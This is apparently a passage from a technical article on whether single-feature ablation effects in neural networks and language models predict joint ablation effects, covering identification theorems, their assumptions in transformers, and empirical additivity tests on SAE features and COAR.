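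For a yes-or-no outcome, the method amounts to expanding the log odds into single effects and interactions, then setting some interactions to zero. Here it removes the interaction between features 1 and 3 and the three-way interaction. If every feature has its own factor, the method reduces to the sum rule for log odds. When the recorded outcome x can take more than two values, the researcher multiplies and divides the distributions in the same way at each value of x, then rescales the result.

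### Which combinations the factors reach

The main theorem of Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues applies when the groups fit together like a tree, as the two pairs in the example do. It shows that the researcher can identify every combination if all the distributions, including the one to predict, have the same support, and if the researcher has tested every combination of switches within each group while leaving all other features alone.

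If 16 features form a chain in which only neighbours share a factor, these conditions require 32 experiments instead of 65,536: one without ablations, 16 single ablations and 15 ablations of neighbouring pairs. If every feature has its own factor, 17 experiments are enough. If all 16 share one factor, the method can't predict any untested combination.

Some patterns don't form a tree. If each pair among three features shares a factor, the pairs form a loop, but the triple ablation is still identifiable from the other seven experiments:

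p(1,2,3) ∝ p(none) × p(1,2) × p(1,3) × p(2,3) / [p(1) × p(2) × p(3)]

where p(1,2) is the distribution with features 1 and 2 ablated. To find such formulas in general, Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues solve a set of linear equations for the power to which each measured distribution should be raised. If the equations have no solution, then except in special cases no formula made of products and ratios can give the answer.

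Single ablations may predict a joint effect without testing the assumption behind the prediction. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues point out that when each factor contains one switch, single interventions identify the effect of every combination but can't by themselves show that the factorisation is false. Testing whether two features share a factor requires a run that ablates both, or some other knowledge of the system.

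Hidden causes are allowed in principle, but they tend to merge the factors, because a product that holds for each value of a hidden cause usually stops being a product after averaging over that cause. In the example with one shared coin and Y = 3·C, multiplying the two single-intervention distributions of the features and output, then dividing by the distribution with no intervention, gives the correct average of 1.5 at (0, 0). This works because C can be determined exactly from the output, so it is not really hidden. If the output takes the wrong one of its two values on a tenth of prompts, the same calculation gives about 1.25, while the true joint average is still 1.5.

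The product for two interventions has a natural causal reading. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, divide a system into an upstream and a downstream part. One intervention changes the distribution of the upstream part, and the other changes how the downstream part responds to it. If neither change alters the other, the joint distribution is

p(both) ∝ p(first only) × p(second only) / p(neither)

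The mediated path that defeats the sum rule causes no trouble here, because the downstream part still responds to whatever the upstream part does.

### Predicting gene and protein experiments

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested their method on two simulated biological systems. The first was based on data from a network of 11 proteins and related molecules with four possible interventions. They trained on the untouched condition and the four single interventions, then predicted the other 11 combinations. The second was based on a network of ten genes from the DREAM benchmark. They trained on the untouched condition and ten single interventions, then predicted all 45 pairs. Neither dataset included the joint experiments needed to check the predictions, so they fitted two simulators to each, one with a loop-free causal order and one with factors, and treated the simulators' joint results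 as the truth.

As expected, the method that assumes a causal order and the factor methods were each most accurate on the simulator that matched their assumptions. One version of the factor method was stable across both gene simulators, while the causal-order method made much larger errors on the one that violated its assumptions. A second version of the factor method, which reweights existing runs to resemble the target combination, did well on the protein data but poorly on the gene data. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues suggest that the gene knockdowns changed the distributions too much for reweighting to work.

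They also tried a general-purpose learning algorithm that predicted the output from the switches alone. It did surprisingly well on the gene data, where it essentially matched linear regression. Linear regression on the switches is a version of the sum rule, so the more elaborate methods had little room for improvement on the gene data. The protein effects were less additive, and their combinations were difficult to predict without assumptions about structure.

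### A combination that is possible but never seen

Even when the distributions share the same support, a prediction from finite data can be inaccurate. For example, if a recorded quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in untouched runs, and each of two interventions shifts its mean to 3, the product formula puts the joint mean at 6. All four distributions have the same support because a bell curve has positive density everywhere, but an untouched run exceeds 6 only about once in a billion. The formula therefore divides by a density in a region with no data from untouched runs, where a small error in the fitted curve's tail can become a large error in the prediction.

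Soiffer and colleagues found this problem in diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise. These models learn the slope of the logarithm of each distribution, so distributions can be multiplied and divided by adding and subtracting slopes. Doing this at every denoising step is only an approximation, and newer methods correct for it. But when typical samples from the target combination were rare in all the training distributions, errors in the learned slopes often mattered more than the approximation, and the correction tended to reinforce those errors. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some such settings no efficient method applied after training can produce the right samples, even though the joint distribution is identifiable.

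### Additive changes before a nonlinear output

Interventions may also add up inside the system even though their effects on the output do not. Joshi and colleagues consider it an open research question under what conditions edits to a model's representations combine additively. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for systems in which each intervention shifts a hidden vector z by a fixed amount, several interventions shift it by the sum of those amounts, and an unknown function converts z into the measurements. Adding several steering directions to the activations at one layer works the same way, with the rest of the network as the unknown function.

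For example, suppose z is a single number with median 0 and the measurement is e^z, so its median is 1 without any intervention. One intervention shifts z by 1 and raises the median measurement to 2.7. Another shifts z by 2 and raises the median measurement to 7.4. Together they shift z by 3 and raise it to 20.1, whereas adding the two separate increases to the original median would predict only 9.1.

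The theorem lets a researcher predict the full distribution of measurements under a new combination without knowing the function or the shifts. It assumes that z is Gaussian before the interventions and has a known number of dimensions, and that the function is smooth and can be inverted to recover z. The interventions in the training data must also shift z in enough independent directions to cover all its dimensions. The researcher can then predict the effect of any linear combination of the tested interventions, including two tested only separately. The researcher cannot predict the effect of an untested intervention, even if it shifts z in a direction covered by the training data, because nothing in the data links its label to that shift.

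Unlike the theorem of Kekić and colleagues, this one doesn't require private hidden causes. Everything that varies between runs can affect all the measurements through z, as long as it doesn't change the shifts. The requirement that the function be invertible is harder to meet, because it takes at least as many measurements as z has dimensions. A single score isn't enough when z has many dimensions.

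von Kügelgen and colleagues trained a neural network based on this model. In simulations, it accurately predicted the distributions that the theorem says are identifiable, while the methods they compared it with did not. On data from real experiments that altered one or two genes at a time, it outperformed earlier deep-learning methods but only matched its own linear counterpart.

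## Does a language model satisfy the assumptions of these theorems?

Nobody appears to have applied either theorem to a language model. Saengkyongam and Silva tested their theorem on simulated data, some of it modelled on gene measurements, and Kekić and colleagues used only synthetic data. A language model breaks most of the theorems' assumptions if we take them literally, but some of these violations matter little.

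### Gaussian noise

In a transformer, the noise term UY stands for everything about the prompt that affects the output without passing through the analysed features. If all the features come from one SAE at one layer, none of them influences another, and each feature's noise is its activity minus its mean. The Gaussian theorem then requires the activities themselves to be Gaussian.

SAE activities do not behave this way. They form a sparse vector with no negative entries, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) counts a feature as dense once it is active more than 10% of the time. The distribution of a feature that is zero on 99% of tokens has a spike at zero and a tail of positive values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also reports an informal observation that the distributions often have several peaks, especially in early layers.

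Raw activations are closer to Gaussian than SAE features are. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama-3-8B, the values in the vectors entering the attention and MLP blocks have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, while those inside the blocks have a more sharply peaked one. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports a similar bell shape for the vectors entering the MLPs, apart from a few extreme outliers. A researcher could therefore use the activation's component along a direction as the feature, instead of the SAE's activity. But the theorem requires the features and the output's noise to be jointly Gaussian, and a bell-shaped histogram of activations doesn't show that.

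Non-Gaussian noise alone doesn't invalidate the subtraction for two features. But if a researcher fits the Gaussian version anyway, the correction will grow in proportion to a feature's distance from its mean, and the true correction may not.

### Noise that only adds

Additivity is a much stronger requirement. It means that changing the features from one combination of values to another changes the output by the same amount on every prompt. For example, a feature for France would have to raise the score of "Paris" as much in a recipe as in a question about capitals.

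Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads twice, once by the effect of restoring a head's normal output in a run on an altered prompt and once by the effect of removing it from a normal run. The two effects are equal if the rest of the model doesn't change what the head contributes. On a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation in GPT-2 Small was 0.996. On Greater-Than, a task about completing a range of years, it was 0.513 in GPT-2 Small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. These results suggest that additivity is a reasonable approximation only across very similar prompts, though a rank correlation doesn't measure how large the prediction errors are.

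The same condition applies among features in different layers, where an earlier feature must shift a later one by a fixed amount. But an SAE feature can't fall below zero, so an earlier feature can reduce it by 3, for example, only on prompts where it would otherwise be at least 3.

To see what goes wrong, let C be 1 on the half of prompts that ask for a city, let A1 match C with probability 0.8, let A2 be an independent fair coin, and let Y = C·A2. Feature 2 matters only when the prompt asks for a city. Zero-ablating A1 has no effect and zero-ablating A2 lowers the average output by 0.25, as does ablating both, so the sum rule is exact. The subtraction from the Gaussian proof goes as follows:

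- A2 set to 0, A1 observed at 0: the output averages 0
- A2 set to random natural values, A1 observed at 0: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- A1 set to 0: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The correction is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the method predicts an output of 0.15 with both features ablated, but the true output is 0. The method treats C's effect as a constant shift, but C changes the strength of feature 2.

This assumption is easy to test for features from one layer. If it holds, changing one feature from one fixed value to another changes the output by the same amount on every prompt where the other analysed features have the same values.

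### Separate terms in the output

The theorem of Kekić and colleagues lets the hidden cause change a feature's strength but requires each feature to have its own term in the output. The final normalisation alone breaks this condition. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds up the direct contributions of attention heads to a difference of scores, but sensibly doesn't assume that the total equals the effect of an intervention. It measures that effect by changing all the selected heads in one forward pass.

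Interactions between the features are less damaging to the formula than one might expect, because the formula still works when each hidden cause is private and the hidden causes don't interact with one another. When they do, the size of the error depends on how strong the confounding is. Suppose the output is a product of two parts, one for each feature and its own hidden cause, and neither feature influences the other. Write sk for the average of part k when the researcher sets the feature and ok for its average when the feature is only observed at the same value. Then:

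- true joint average: s1·s2
- formula: s1·o2 + o1·s2 − o1·o2
- difference: (s1 − o1)·(s2 − o2)

The error is the product of the two confounding biases. In the earlier example with Y = 4·C1·C2, each bias is 0.3, so the error is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36, the difference between the formula's 0.64 and the true average of 1. If each bias were 0.03, the error would be a hundred times smaller.

In the same model, the sum rule's error is the product of the two features' average effects on their parts, so it can be large even without confounding. This is the best argument for the formula over the sum rule, but it depends on the hidden causes being private.

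### A private hidden cause for each feature

This is the assumption that language models most plainly violate. A prompt about a French election can activate features for France, voting, political parties and journalistic style, and its topic also affects the output through paths that the analysis leaves out.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) derive the SAE's training objective from a topic model, a statistical model that treats each document as a mixture of themes. They conclude that SAE features are thematic components rather than directions for steering. Their work supports the analogy, but they studied embeddings, which summarise whole texts or images, and measured nothing inside a language model.

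Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They grouped their prompts by task, answer and length in tokens, because differences between these groups otherwise accounted for most of the typical linear relation between a feature and the output. The answer and the length are thus causes that many features share. Grouping holds both fixed, but it left at most eleven prompts per group in their evaluation data, and other properties of the prompt still vary within a group.

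Experimenters can also remove a shared cause when they train the SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes the dominant direction of variation, which dozens of features otherwise reconstruct together. The SAE learns from activations without that direction, and the experimenters then add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in a separately trained SAE rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. However, the method removes only one direction, and a prompt's topic involves many.

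Testing for shared causes requires no interventions if the features come from one layer. The architecture prevents features in the same layer from influencing each other, so if each has its own separate cause, their activities must be statistically independent. Suppose two features each fire on 1% of prompts. If they were independent, they would fire together on one prompt in 10,000, so if they fire together on one in 500, they share a cause. Some SAEs fail this test by design because they keep a fixed number of the most active features on each token, so keeping one feature can exclude another.

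If the assumption fails, the formula can be wrong even where the sum rule is exact, as in the example of two features that copied the same coin. Grouping the features into blocks doesn't help if one topic influences all of them, because they then form a single block. The Gaussian theorem doesn't have this problem because it allows the noise terms to be correlated.

### A known causal order

A language model fits the assumption that the causal graph has no loops better than a biological network does. Saengkyongam and Silva had to remove loops from their gene network before they could use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a neural network together with a distribution of prompts as an SCM whose causal graph is the computation graph. In a transformer, this graph has no loops because earlier layers affect later ones and attention moves information only from earlier positions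 to later ones. Features from the same layer can go in any order within the causal ordering.

Loops can still appear, depending on how a researcher defines the variables. When a model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of the next input, so a feature in layer 20 at one word can influence a feature in layer 5 at the next. If the researcher averages each feature over the generated text, the two averages influence each other. Using a separate variable for each feature at each word removes the loop.

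Re-encoding an edited activation can also make features in the same layer seem to influence each other, so the researcher should keep the features' values from before the edit.

If the order were wrong, the Gaussian method would estimate the features' equations from the wrong interventions and miscalculate their noise. The additive formula doesn't use the order.

### Interventions that change only one variable

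Editing an activation leaves the network's other equations unchanged, as do(x) requires, because the weights stay the same. Whether the edit changes only one variable depends on what the feature represents.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates the problem using simulated activations made from five known features, with an average of two active at a time. One common feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with the correct average number of active units recovered all five features, but when an SAE had too few active units, it mixed part of the common feature into its units for the other four. Ablating any of those units would therefore also remove some of the common feature.

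Two units can appear to interact only because each carries part of a common feature. Suppose that feature has strength 1, each unit carries 0.3 of it, and a later neuron responds only if the strength is at least 0.5. Ablating either unit alone leaves 0.7, so the neuron still responds, but ablating both leaves 0.4, and it stops. A researcher would conclude that the two units' own concepts interact, although the effect comes entirely from the common feature.

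A second problem is that edits can produce activations that no prompt would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also compared natural and edited activations for three common methods: adding an average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping learned directions between prompts. In all three, the edited activations differed from the natural ones by more than the natural ones differed from each other.

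Joint ablations tend to move activations further than single ones. Two edits of length 5 at right angles shift the activation by 7.1, and sixteen such edits, all at right angles to each other, shift it by 20. A joint ablation is therefore more likely to move the activation into a region where the network behaves in a way that no single ablation revealed. Grant and colleagues call such a shift "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway or causes an undetected change in behaviour, and harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. Even a harmless shift may mislead someone studying an individual step of the computation.

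How much unusual activations matter depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know what happens when two features are off, the network's output under joint ablation answers that, however unusual the activation. That output may not show what the features do on ordinary prompts. A hidden pathway that becomes active only under joint ablation is an interaction that single-ablation data do not contain. Researchers can look for warning signs by comparing how far activations are from natural ones after single and joint ablations, but only the output of a joint run shows whether the distance matters.

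### Combinations that occur naturally

To predict the effect of a combination of feature values, the additive formula needs examples of that combination in both untouched runs and single-intervention runs. Zero ablation of sparse features usually meets this requirement. If 16 features each fire independently on 1% of prompts, all of them are already off on 85% of prompts.

Features that cover complementary cases are harder to handle. Suppose one feature marks singular nouns, another marks plural nouns, and the researcher analyses only nouns. Ablating either feature can leave both off, but both are never off in runs without ablation, so the formula's last term can't be calculated from data. A regression will still produce a number for that term, but the number will depend entirely on the assumed shape of the function.

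Attention heads are even harder because a head's output is a vector with many entries, and practically no prompt produces exactly the average vector that mean ablation inserts. The researcher has to rely on prompts that produce a vector close to it, and with dozens of entries there may be none. Reducing the head's output to its component along one direction helps, but the rest of the output then becomes one of the hidden causes.

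Even when the recorded combination occurs naturally, the full activation may not. Ablating two features on a prompt about France sets both to zero but leaves everything else about France in place, whereas most prompts where both are naturally zero concern other subjects. Guo and colleagues found a related gap for steering, where typically almost all of an edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied within their groups of prompts. This is partly because activations from eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions, and Guo and colleagues note that a larger population might vary in many more. The additive theorem doesn't require the full activation to occur naturally, but it requires any resulting difference in the output to fit into separate terms with private hidden causes.

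### The number of values to test

An ablation study typically tries one replacement value for each feature, which is enough for the additive formula but not for the Gaussian proof.

For two features from the same layer, resample ablation, which copies feature 2's activity from a randomly chosen prompt, produces exactly the spread of values that the proof requires. The correction for feature 1 at a given value is the average output when feature 1 is observed at that value and feature 2 is resampled, minus the average output when feature 1 is set to that value. The researcher then needs only one more set of runs, with feature 2 at its target value. If too few values are tested, the prediction depends on a guess about how the output varies between them.

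### Averages over all prompts

Both theorems predict an average over all prompts, but ablation studies usually report effects on prompts where the features are active. Suppose that among 10,000 prompts, each of two features fires on 100 and both fire on 20. Ablating both lowers the output by 1 where only one was active and by 5 where both were. The average over all prompts is

−(160 × 1 + 20 × 5) / 10,000 = −0.026

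An estimate that is wrong by 0.01 on average could be wrong by 5 on the 20 prompts where both features fire. Those are the only prompts where the joint ablation differs from a single ablation.

For two features in one layer, the additive formula is especially weak on prompts where both fire, because it uses no runs on such prompts. It averages over runs with feature 1 ablated and feature 2 naturally off, runs with feature 2 ablated and feature 1 naturally off, and runs with no ablation and both features off. The sum rule does use single-feature effects measured on prompts where both fire.

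If the researcher restricts the analysis to prompts where both features fire, neither feature is ever naturally zero, so the formula has no data for the combination of feature values it needs. The theorem can apply over all prompts, but the effect it predicts is then an average taken mostly over prompts where the ablation changes nothing. The researcher could instead set each feature to its typical active value, which does occur on the restricted prompts, but that would no longer be an ablation.

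Predicting the effect on one particular prompt goes beyond predicting the average effect over a set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues hold that interventions can support claims about the average, and they distinguish these from claims about what the model would have done on a given prompt under an intervention that nobody ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for the general error of measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, and lists it separately from ordinary sampling error.

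### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Published interpretability work rarely sets out its assumptions in this way. In a May 2026 position paper, Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None of the ten had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Four never stated these assumptions explicitly, and six discussed them only in part. Five treated a performance score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that would justify it. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common these practices are across the field.

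Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This second result is weaker than it looks because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they couldn't check the main text. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how strictly they resolved the coders' disagreements.

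Their proposal doesn't depend on these counts. They want authors who make causal claims to list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. One assumption they list for activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, which is the danger Grant and colleagues describe.

The choice of variables is an assumption too, because both theorems take the features as given. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed that the usual criteria can fail to single out one mechanistic explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations in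 terms of logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons so that intervening on a step always gave the same result as intervening on the matching neurons.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks differ drastically from language models, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should demonstrate that it does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which counts against the objection that different circuits might be equivalent descriptions of the same computation.

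A joint effect can be identifiable even when several explanations fit, because they might all predict the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. Two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is A OR B. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Ablating only A rules out the first circuit, because the output doesn't change, and ablating only B rules out the second for the same reason. But all three circuits correctly predict that ablating both units would reduce the output to zero.

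The three circuits give the same joint effect only because none of them includes a third route from input to output. Both models in the earlier Paris example had the same two copies, and adding a third removed the joint effect without changing the result of any single-feature ablation. What a researcher can conclude from single-feature ablations therefore depends on which alternative circuits they consider.

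### Testing the assumptions on the network itself

Many of these assumptions can be tested in a language model. A biologist may have to trust an assumption, but someone with a network's weights can intervene on any part of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about interpretability in general. Checking independence within a layer requires only runs without interventions, and checking that an effect is constant across prompts requires only single interventions.

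The reply is weaker for interactions. A researcher can confirm that two features have separate terms only by ablating them together, and then no longer needs a theorem for that pair. The theorems are useful only if tests on some combinations justify predictions for others. Suppose a researcher draws 300 pairs at random from 10,000 features and finds no interaction in any of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 1% of pairs could still interact, which is about 500,000 of the 50 million pairs. Researchers also rarely choose which features to ablate together at random. They choose features that seem to serve the same behaviour, and those are more likely to share causes and to compensate for each other's loss.

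| Assumption | Theorem | In a transformer | Test | Error if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Gaussian | False for SAE features, closer for raw activations | Plot the activities | Correction has the wrong shape |
| Noise only adds | Gaussian | Doubtful except across similar prompts | Compare one feature's effect across prompts | Treats a change in a feature's strength as a constant shift |
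| Separate terms | Additive | Not exact | Run a sample of joint ablations | Product of the confounding biases, if hidden causes are private |
| Private hidden causes | Additive | False when features share a topic | Check independence within a layer | Can be wrong where the sum rule is exact |
| Known order | Gaussian | Given by the architecture | Set one feature and watch the others | Wrong equations and noise |
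| Clean interventions | Both | Exact edit, but features may be mixed | Vary the SAE's sparsity, measure distance from natural activations | False or unseen interactions |
| Natural combinations | Both | Common for sparse features at zero, rare for heads at their mean | Count the matching runs | Prediction rests on an assumed function |
| Many values per feature | Gaussian | Easy to collect, often missing from ablation data | Compare tested values with the natural range | Guesswork between tested values |
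| Average over all prompts | Both | Differs from the usual target | Measure effects separately where both features fire | Large errors on the prompts of interest |

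## How well do single effects predict joint effects in tests on real models?

Many experiments have measured joint effects in language models, but few test the sum rule directly. Often the experimenters ablate random combinations of features, fit an additive model to the results and check its predictions on other combinations. Such a model can predict joint effects well even when single ablations predict them badly, because its fitted effect for a feature differs from the effect of ablating that feature alone.

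### Single-ablation scores and fitted coefficients

A single-ablation score is the change in output when a researcher removes one feature and leaves the rest of the model intact. A fitted coefficient comes from a regression on runs that each remove a random subset of features, so it measures the feature's average effect when other features are usually missing too.

Suppose either of two redundant features is enough to produce an output of 1. The table compares the two methods, with the additive model fitted with equal weight on all four combinations.

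| Features kept | Output | Sum rule | Fitted additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Only feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Each single ablation has no effect, so the sum rule predicts a joint drop of 0, but the true drop is 1. The fitted model gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5, the average of the drop from removing it when the other feature is present (0) and when the other is gone (1). Its output is 1.25 with both features present and 0.25 with both removed, so it correctly predicts a joint drop of 1.

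But the fitted model is off by 0.25 on every output in the table. Its mean squared error is 0.0625, a third of the output's variance (0.1875), and all of that error comes from interaction between the features. The model also predicts that ablating one feature lowers the output by 0.5, when it actually has no effect. So its correct prediction for joint ablation isn't evidence that the features act additively, or that single ablations would have been enough to predict the joint effect.

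This kind of fit always predicts the joint effect of two features correctly, however strongly they interact. With more features, pairwise interactions still cause no error in the predicted effect of removing all of them. Errors come only from interactions among an odd number of features, starting at three. In the three-feature example from the start, the sum rule gave −3.0, while the measured effect was −4.0. Averaging each feature's effect over the four possible backgrounds gives coefficients of −1.875, −2.125 and −0.125, which add up to −4.125.

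The coefficients also depend on how many features each run removes. If each run removes each of the two redundant features with a probability of 5%, each coefficient falls to 0.05 and the predicted joint drop falls to 0.1. Predictions are even less accurate for larger groups of copies, because random runs seldom remove every copy at once. When each run removes half the features, the fitted model predicts a drop of 0.5 from removing a group of four copies and about 0.06 from removing a group of eight, but the true drop is 1 in both cases.

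### Sixteen SAE features at a time

The most detailed measurements for SAE features come from Ma and colleagues. For each prompt, they drew 384 subsets of the 16 most active features, keeping each feature with probability one half. They fitted models to the results from 256 subsets and tested them on the other 128. The additive model has 17 coefficients (a constant and one per feature), and the pairwise model adds one for each of the 120 pairs.

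Their measure of failure is the additivity residual:

additivity residual = mean squared error of the best additive model / variance of the output over subsets

A residual of 0.05 means that the best additive model explains 95% of the variation. Ma and colleagues prove that the residual consists entirely of interactions. If I is the interaction of a set of features, averaged over random backgrounds, and V is the variance of the output, then

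additivity residual = (sum of I² over pairs / 16 + sum of I² over triples / 64 + …) / V

For the two redundant features, I is −1 and V is 3/16, which again gives a third. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate the residual on the test runs, so it also includes some error from fitting the model to limited data.

The tests covered six behaviours in each of three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The behaviours include copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact. In these 18 settings, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. The additive model also ranked the test subsets accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and measured outputs. The pairwise model raised this average to 0.996 and did better in every setting. Replacing its 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples gave worse rankings in all 18 settings, so the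 gain did not come simply from having more coefficients.

Ma and colleagues fitted the additive model to joint runs, so its score of 0.978 does not measure how well the sum rule predicts joint effects. Someone with only the 16 single-ablation effects would not have the fitted coefficients. Several of the 16 features could even form redundant pairs without lowering the score much, if other features caused most of the variation.

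The score also applies mainly to joint ablations that remove about half of the 16 features. Only 137 of the 65,536 possible subsets remove two features or fewer, so a test set of 128 random subsets includes at least one of them on about one prompt in four. The test therefore barely covers the case of a researcher who wants to ablate two features in an otherwise intact model.

Predictions with a high rank correlation can still contain errors that matter. The additive model wrongly predicted whether the output would be higher or lower than the intact model's for 5–13% of test subsets, depending on the setting, compared with 2–11% for the pairwise model. One likely reason is that the intact model, with all 16 features present, is an extreme combination, so the fitted models have to extrapolate to it. The errors were less serious for choosing a good combination. When Ma and colleagues picked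 the test subset with the highest predicted output, the additive model's choice fell short of the best subset by 2.7% of the range from worst to best, and the pairwise model's choice by 0.5%.

### Early layers and late layers

The main results come from layers about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through each language model, where additive models predict joint effects comparatively well. At the earliest layers that Ma and colleagues tested for copying, factual recall and indirect object identification, the residual was between 0.11 and 0.28. For copying in Mistral-7B, the residual fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24.

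The residual was smaller at the latest layer than at the earliest in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was copying in Llama-3.1 8B, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. Much of this trend is probably because a late edit passes through less nonlinear computation before the output. Consistent with that explanation, the residual also fell in eight of nine comparisons when Ma and colleagues replaced the SAE features with random mixtures of them. In all nine, pairs accounted for a larger share of the remaining interaction at the later layer, so a pairwise model leaves more of it unexplained in early layers than in late ones.

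Additivity also tends to worsen as more features are ablated, so a good result for a few features may not hold for a larger set. On a task where Gemma-3 1B must pick the larger of two quantities, the residual was 0.046 with six features and 0.087 with twenty.

### How the choice of features changes the interactions

To test whether SAE features are especially additive, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 random mixtures that span the same directions and have the same total. The SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. In Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the mixtures on verb agreement, but 0.065 and 0.066 on the comparison task.

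Part of this advantage may follow automatically from the experimental setup, in which each feature is either present or absent. Any function of a single on-off variable is additive, so if one feature accounts for most of the effect, even a sharply nonlinear response to it counts as a single effect. Rotation spreads that feature over many new directions, and the same nonlinearity then appears as interaction among them.

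Good reconstruction does not guarantee additivity. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B and found that reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often an additive model predicted the wrong direction of change. The additivity residual correlated with those errors at 0.27 to 0.43.

Training can also reduce the interactions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that use one set of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers. At each MLP neuron, the dominant feature is the one that contributes most to the neuron's input, and the other features' contributions are the measure of interaction. In the middle layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Penalising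 the other contributions during training raised this to 63%.

That measure counts cases where features could interact, even if they don't. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and two features contribute 3 and 2. Removing the first lowers the output from 5 to 2, removing the second lowers it to 3, and removing both lowers it to 0, so the effects add exactly. The measure would still count the contribution of 2. The experimenters therefore compared it with a standard interaction index computed from the neuron's outputs, and the two gave similar results in ablations. They worked mostly with small models and only with MLP layers, so attention and normalisation could still produce interactions that the training penalty does not cover.

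### Adding up single ablations

An earlier paper, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024), did compare the sum of single effects with a fitted model. It introduced COAR, a method that ablates random sets of components and fits an additive model to the outputs. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the components were 22,720 filters, which are small pattern detectors, and the experimenters ablated them by setting their weights to zero. The output was the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes.

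They then removed new random sets of 5% of the filters, about 1,136 at a time. The sum of single ablations had an average correlation of 0.34 with the measured outputs (roughly 12% of the variance), compared with 0.65 (roughly 42%) for the fitted model. The fitted model used 100,000 joint runs per image, more than four times the number of single ablations, but it also beat the alternatives with a half to a fifth as many runs. Most of its advantage therefore came from measuring each filter's effect while many others were missing.

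Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to language models, using groups of weights as components. They fitted both predictive models to runs with 2.5% of the components removed. The table gives the average correlation between these models' predictions and the measured outputs.

| Model and task | Components | 2.5% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, predicting words in short stories | 64,512 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
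| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 55,552 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The correlation for GPT-2 was 0.89 with only 1% removed. These numbers, like the rank correlation of Ma and colleagues, are for models fitted to joint runs. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so a method that predicted half of every joint effect would score 1 but would mislead anyone who needed to know the size of the damage.

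The coefficients worked well for finding a useful combination. Shah and colleagues tested a classifier that had learned from its training data to label any image with a small blue square as an aeroplane. They used the coefficients to select 25 filters and ablated them together. Accuracy on images with the square rose from 37% to 84%, and accuracy on other images changed by no more than one percentage point.

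### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

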